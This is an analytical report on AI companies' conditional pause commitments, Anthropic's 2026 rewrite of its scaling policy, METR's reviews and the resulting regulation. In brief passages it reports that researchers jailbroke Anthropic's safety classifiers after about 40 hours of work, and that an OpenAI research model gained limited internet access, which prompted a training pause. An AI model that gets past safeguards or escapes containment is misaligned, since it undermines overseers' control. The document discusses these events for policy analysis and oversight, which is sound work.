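Karnofsky supported conditional pauses even though he did not think it was safe to continue. In *We're Not Ready*, he wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or a similar outcome, at 10 to 90 percent if developers built sufficiently advanced AI relatively soon and on roughly the current path. He preferred a global pause, backed by regulation, that would cover general improvements in AI capabilities, the algorithms behind them and production of the hardware most useful for large training runs. It would last until it was clear how to go some way further with negligible risk of catastrophe. He disclosed that, through his wife, he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

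He had doubts about what a campaign for an immediate pause would achieve. During a ban on large training runs, companies might still improve their algorithms and stockpile chips, so that progress would be much faster than normal once the ban ended. He still thought a US law limiting training runs to about the size of the largest current ones would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first, because it would show other countries how seriously the US took the threat. He would have opposed a pause by executive order that the next administration was likely to overturn and that did nothing about hardware or algorithms. He had little confidence in either judgement.

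Karnofsky thought conditional pauses were more likely to win broad support, even from people who cared most about staying ahead of other countries, and that further conditions could follow later. He thought the most valuable step was agreeing that the world needs to prepare for a pause at all.

Hubinger, who had helped draft Anthropic's policy, argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of what would end it, and should try to get that condition written into the policies. He thought companies and governments would accept this more readily than an immediate halt because it asks them to give up possible future gains instead of present ones. In his most hopeful scenario, developers eventually reach models that might be able to take over, and cannot proceed until they understand the models' inner workings well enough to show that they are safe. He did not think a full stop was realistic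 yet, and expected that the best route to one would be a policy with thresholds essentially impossible to meet.

This argument depends on companies writing down the conditions for resuming. Critics in the comments replied that companies had not done so. One summarised Anthropic's plan for its higher danger levels as a request to trust the company to work it out later. Another objected that the policy never mentioned that a pause might need to last years, and warned that companies would reinterpret their promises when it counted and carry on with government backing. A further complaint, about tactics, was that a moratorium becomes a little less realistic each time a respected group calls it unrealistic.

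simeon_c (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, was harsher. The writer, Siméon Campos, who later co-wrote the study by Stelling and colleagues, argued that the framework allowed "overselling while underdelivering" and expected it to do harm by default. He suggested in the same post that companies call their policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments".

Christiano helped design the policies but shared some of their critics' views. He wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that pausing immediately would be the safest course in an ideal world. He thought current risk was low enough for companies to continue if they had a good plan for detecting and reacting to danger, including specific conditions for a pause. He thought very good policies might cut the risk tenfold, and a lasting global pause that covered hardware would cut it further.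 He accepted that people could reasonably refuse to call a 1 percent risk of extinction "responsible".

Christiano and Karnofsky agreed with supporters of an immediate pause that a well-enforced global pause would be safer. The two sides disagreed about whether demanding one would make it more likely, and neither had much evidence. A commenter on Karnofsky's post pointed to surveys suggesting that the public would support a strongly enforced global pause. Another commenter doubted that this support would last if the pause covered hardware and so damaged the chip industry.

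This dispute led METR to revise ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Policies* in October 2023. The original had called the policies "a pragmatic middle ground". METR replaced this with a claim of "broad appeal" and added that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. In the main text of the revised page, METR rejects the idea that the policies can replace regulation. But it mentions the worry that conditional pauses would look like a substitute for an immediate global pause only in a footnote, which a policymaker could easily miss.

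### What the companies wrote

In December 2025, METR counted nine of twelve policies that provide for halting deployment and eight that provide for halting development. The passages behind these counts vary widely in strength, as the policies of six companies show.

| Company | Halting deployment | Halting development |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Advisers can find safeguards insufficient; leadership decides and may accept remaining risk | Halt at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
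| Google DeepMind | Gives examples of when risk is acceptable | Same passage |
| Meta | No release at the High level | Stop at the Critical level if the risk cannot be mitigated |
| Microsoft | Pause until protections can meet the risk | Same sentence |
| G42 | Restrict deployment if the required safeguards are unachievable | Pause if the required security is unachievable |
| Amazon | No deployment until adequate safeguards are in place | Not counted by METR |

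Microsoft makes the plainest commitment. It promises to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate, though Microsoft judges what is sufficient. Amazon is equally firm about deployment but makes no such promise about development, so it could keep training a model that had crossed its threshold for automated AI research as long as it didn't deploy the model.

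Meta promises to stop only if a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to catastrophe, so a model that matches what is already available might not qualify. Meta also pauses while it investigates whether other barriers would prevent the catastrophe. If it finds some, it updates its scenarios and assesses the model again. G42 clearly commits to pausing development when security falls short, but its "restricted" deployment could still mean a limited release. Its initial thresholds also cover only biological and cyber threats.

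The passage METR quotes for OpenAI's deployment condition explains who decides but does not promise a halt. Elsewhere in its framework, OpenAI states more firmly that it does not deploy models at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. It promises to halt development only at the Critical level, which is set very high for self-improvement. But OpenAI has not yet specified the safeguards that would end that halt. Of the six companies' policies, OpenAI's development halt and Microsoft's open-ended pause come closest to METR's indefinite pause.

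Google DeepMind's text does not commit the company to stop. It describes when the company may proceed but does not state what happens otherwise. The conditions for proceeding are only examples, and one of them allows security that matches that of other models with similar ability or risk.

METR's count is generous, given that it defines both elements as "commitments". It includes NVIDIA under development for mentioning "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", without specifying when that would be. Read strictly, the quoted passages commit six companies to halting development in some circumstances: Anthropic, OpenAI, Magic, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Magic, a developer of coding models, also makes an unusual commitment to halt if its models pass certain benchmark scores before its tests for dangerous capabilities are ready.

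Stelling and colleagues reached a less favourable result. They scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, one of which was a clear policy of pausing development when protections fall short. Commitments worded as "we may consider" scored lower than those worded as "we will". The highest score on this criterion was 50 percent, which indicates a structured approach with important gaps. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI received that score, and the other eight companies scored 25 percent or less.

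Some of these scores are hard to reconcile with the policies' wording. Microsoft and G42 are in the bottom group despite their firm wording, while xAI is in the top group for a statement that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". METR doesn't count xAI as having a condition for halting development. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement, so the ranking deserves less weight than the fact that even the highest score was low. A company could improve a great deal on many aspects of governance by copying a competitor's policy, but no competitor had a policy on halting development that was good enough to copy.

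The law may make companies even more reluctant to write firm promises. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, so a company that writes "will halt" takes on a legal risk it could avoid by writing "may consider". The European Code of Practice does more to counter this because it sets its own stopping rule. Signatories may proceed with a model only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must first take measures to make them acceptable.

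## Did the commitments hold as models became more capable?

Anthropic kept its commitment in 2025, when its models came close to the threshold for weapons advice. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise to pause, before its models reached the capability levels at which that promise would have been hardest to keep.

Anthropic's policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was for models that might help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. By May 2025 Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that this risk was low, so it applied the ASL-3 protections without proof that the risk was high. Critics had feared that companies would treat an unclear test result as permission to continue without protections, but Anthropic did not do so in this case.

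### What the 2025 protections achieved

The main new protection was a set of classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the February rewrite, Karnofsky (2026) argued that Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like its policy. Staff had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep their running costs low, handle complaints about harmless requests being blocked, and get partner companies to run the same checks. Much of this work fell to people with other priorities, and a published goal gave them a reason to do it. He was unsure whether the result justified the effort.

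Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that the result had much value. He guessed that about ten hours of work would get a forbidden answer out of any model, which is little effort for someone building a biological weapon. But his example was a chemical weapon, which the ASL-3 protections did not cover at the time. One of the researchers behind that jailbreak replied that the team had later got past the biological safeguards too, after roughly 40 hours of work, and that the vulnerability was patched after they reported it.

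Forty hours is one working week for a specialist. A novice would need longer, and monitoring might catch their many failed attempts. The classifiers made an attack harder, but they did not meet the standard in Karnofsky's 2024 example, which was to reliably stop a determined actor.

The record on security is more mixed. Some Anthropic staff thought ASL-3 should stop even a technically skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the model weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others thought it need not cover such insiders. He thinks Anthropic would probably have met that easier standard without its most prominent new measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. He also worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would help against all sorts of attack. This experience somewhat weakens his 2024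 argument that work on securing the weights would seldom be wasted.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. That version already had an escape clause for competition from less careful rivals. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company is now willing to cross a threshold first.

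Anthropic's stated reason is that pausing alone may not help if careless rivals continue, which is the usual defence of an escape clause. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic still wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Four things replaced the old commitment:

- **Industry-wide recommendations.** For each threshold, the policy sets out what every leading developer should do, next to the smaller set of things Anthropic plans to do regardless. For automated AI research, the industry should be able to show that even teams backed by top-tier states could not use the models, or stolen weights, to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan promises "moonshot" research projects on security.
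- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap.** This is a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on. One is to build a largely automated method of attacking its own systems that finds more than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme do. The goals are not binding.
- **Risk Reports.** Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes an assessment of the overall risk from its models, including those it uses only internally. The reports must discuss any gap between its protections and its recommendations for the industry.
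- **External review.** Once models are capable enough, outside experts without major conflicts of interest must see the report with few or no redactions and publish a review. Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require this, but that it was already running trials.

The threshold for automated AI research is meant to match the point at which external review becomes mandatory. Crossing it therefore now leads to external review, whereas under the old policy it could have led to a pause.

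In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic keeps a conditional version of the old promise by committing to follow its industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, described this as a commitment to do "as well or better" if all its competitors are transparently doing the right thing. One careless or secretive competitor is therefore enough to release Anthropic from the commitment. Karnofsky described the appendix as mainly a signal of intentions, because a company can rarely know how good its rivals' protections are.

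Anthropic revised the policy four more times, and version 3.4 has been in force since 8 July 2026. It keeps the February structure but changes some of the thresholds. In the April version, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons required potential damage far beyond that of Covid-19. The July version requires only comparable potential damage, but the model must be able to substitute for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. The new threshold therefore requires less damage but probably a more capable model.

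### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, a month after he joined Anthropic, and he led the work on the new policy. So when Anthropic reissued its commitment in May 2025, he was working on it full-time and trying to have it removed.

Karnofsky wrote that the new policy mainly corrected design flaws. He considered the lack of political will for regulation fairly old news, but it explains why the flaws mattered. The original hope was that governments would be alarmed enough to act when a model crossed a threshold. He had helped design the scheme in 2023, when strong regulation looked most likely, but by 2026 he saw little appetite for treating AI as dangerous until proven safe.

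The scheme also relied on evidence being clearer than it was. There turned out to be a wide "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but can't show that it is high either. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, and after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that its models posed a high biological risk. It added that more powerful models are out by the time such studies finish. Karnofsky concluded that a company that paused in the grey zone would seem to be raising a false alarm.

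Karnofsky also saw no plausible way for Anthropic to have the next level of protections ready in time without pausing, perhaps for years. People generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require security against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the corresponding capabilities within two years. ASL-3 had worked because it was ambitious but achievable, whereas ASL-4 left staff to choose between projects unlikely to succeed and incremental work done in the hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

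This created an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because such a declaration could have badly damaged the company with little benefit to the public that he could see. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that protections were on track, but he didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, counts this incentive among the main justifications for the rewrite.

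The argument is serious and comes from someone who saw the decisions being made, but it applies to any threshold with expensive consequences, including one written into law. A company that sells models also has commercial reasons to report low risk whether or not a pause is at stake. Six months after Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, its public risk report still gave readers little idea of how close its research was to a twofold acceleration. Dropping the pause doesn't seem to have made the company eager to report reaching a threshold.

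Critics also rejected the idea that Anthropic had to take political will as a given. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter on Karnofsky's post, argued that developers help to create it, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spent years dismissing the idea of a pause. McInnis wrote that if competition was forcing the company to give up something good for human survival, it should be saying so as loudly as it could. Karnofsky did write that keeping AI safe can't be left to the companies, but another commenter wished he had given the point more than a single sentence two-thirds of the way down the post.

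Karnofsky and Mowshowitz also disagree about what made the old policy work. Karnofsky thinks it worked mostly because everyone in the company knew that leadership had publicly backed a goal, so missing it would be embarrassing. He thinks a roadmap can do the same, and he expects realistic goals to motivate people better than impossible ones. Mowshowitz replied that public anger over broken commitments enforced the policy, and that a list of aspirations gives people much less to be angry about. The ASL-3 episode fits both accounts, because the company met its goal and its willingness to stop was never tested.

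### Had anyone promised a unilateral pause?

Many people who followed Anthropic thought it had committed to pausing under certain conditions. Habryka wrote that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said at events that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not withstand state-backed hackers. He also cited a 2023 exchange in which someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would actually pause. Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the commitment, and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy".

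Hubinger said in 2026 that he had only defended the clarity of the text, and had not claimed that it would never change. He added that his case for the policies had always depended on their becoming regulation, which he now thought extremely unlikely. This defence is weak, because the original complaint was about what Anthropic would do, and a reader would reasonably have taken his answer to it as reassurance on that point. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded more. He wrote that the first version of the policy and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they proved, and that this "reflected pretty poor judgement". He included himself in that criticism.

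Habryka exempted Karnofsky from the charge, but another commenter did not, citing the Carnegie Endowment primer and *We're Not Ready*. Karnofsky replied that all his writing on if-then commitments had relied on government policy to deliver the benefits and had generally discussed escape clauses. He wrote in the post that a voluntary pause was never a core goal.

The primer largely supports Karnofsky's account, since it includes a sample escape clause and sets low expectations for voluntary commitments, though someone who read only its definition of the commitments would expect a delay. He has plainly changed his mind about how useful such promises are. He wrote in February that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought, and that he wished the original policy had given less of an impression of a unilateral commitment. He accepts that a unilateral pause might one day be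 right and has a private document about when it would be, but he doesn't trust himself to turn those conditions into a rule.

Even Habryka thought Anthropic was right to drop the old policy, because it had been unworkable from the start. He complained that some people had judged Anthropic, or decided whether to work there, partly based on a promise the company could revise. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few concrete examples of this.

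Anthropic was still losing support over its February decision nine months later. On 18 November 2026, The Next Web reported that month, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the loss of the pause commitment. Within a week the center counted more than 1,000 signatories, ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster.

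### METR's response

Painter, of METR, took the rewrite as a sign that Anthropic needed to "shift into triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He liked the emphasis on public risk reports and roadmaps, but worried that without a fixed tripwire the danger might rise gradually, with no single moment setting off an alarm.

METR's emphasis has moved in a similar direction. In 2023 it was designing commitments for companies to adopt. In the discussion of Karnofsky's post, a METR staff member said its aim was to make sure that an AI catastrophe does not take the world by surprise. METR would do this by continually assessing how dangerous current systems are and checking companies' safety claims. The staff member thought this had been the broad plan all along, but said METR might once have put more weight on conditional commitments.

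METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the clearest example of its new role. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Unlike a written policy, a review based on unpublished evidence can show the public that a company's argument is weak, but the reviewer has no power to stop the company.

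### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI did pause some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August, as Axios reported at the time, it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models learn from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the second pause came about because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

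OpenAI's September pause in training followed a containment failure, not a test showing that a model had crossed a capability threshold. Training resumed without live internet access, and OpenAI introduced a system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

In February Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any leading company would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. An eleven-day pause in response to an accident doesn't contradict him, but it does show that a leading developer can briefly stop its most important work without waiting for its rivals, at least when the problem is concrete and the company knows how to fix it. The pause that Anthropic's higher safety levels might have required would meet neither condition.

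### How much of the scheme became law

Regulation arrived roughly on the schedule Karnofsky sketched in 2024, but it adopted only part of the idea of if-then commitments. Anthropic counts California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice as successes for its policy because all three call for published frameworks on catastrophic risk.

California's law has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to have a framework covering thresholds and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers (2026). Illinois passed a similar law that takes effect at the same time. From 2028, it will also require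 annual independent audits of large developers, which the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes as a first for an American state.

These are duties to publish, report and submit to audit, and none specifies a capability at which a developer must stop. Karnofsky wrote in February that regulation had not come close to requiring a pause under any circumstances. One commenter objected that the European Code's stopping rule does require a pause in some circumstances. That rule is the closest legal equivalent to the "then" in an if-then commitment, but each company judges for itself whether its risks are acceptable.

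A firm promise to halt could be enforceable in California, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer contains one, and the company keeps its legal compliance documents separate from the policy. Karnofsky observed that lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do than what no company does. He concluded that companies should adopt more protections that don't slow them down, which legislators can then make compulsory. Mowshowitz countered that if law follows existing practice, a company that gives up a commitment makes the law less likely ever to require one.
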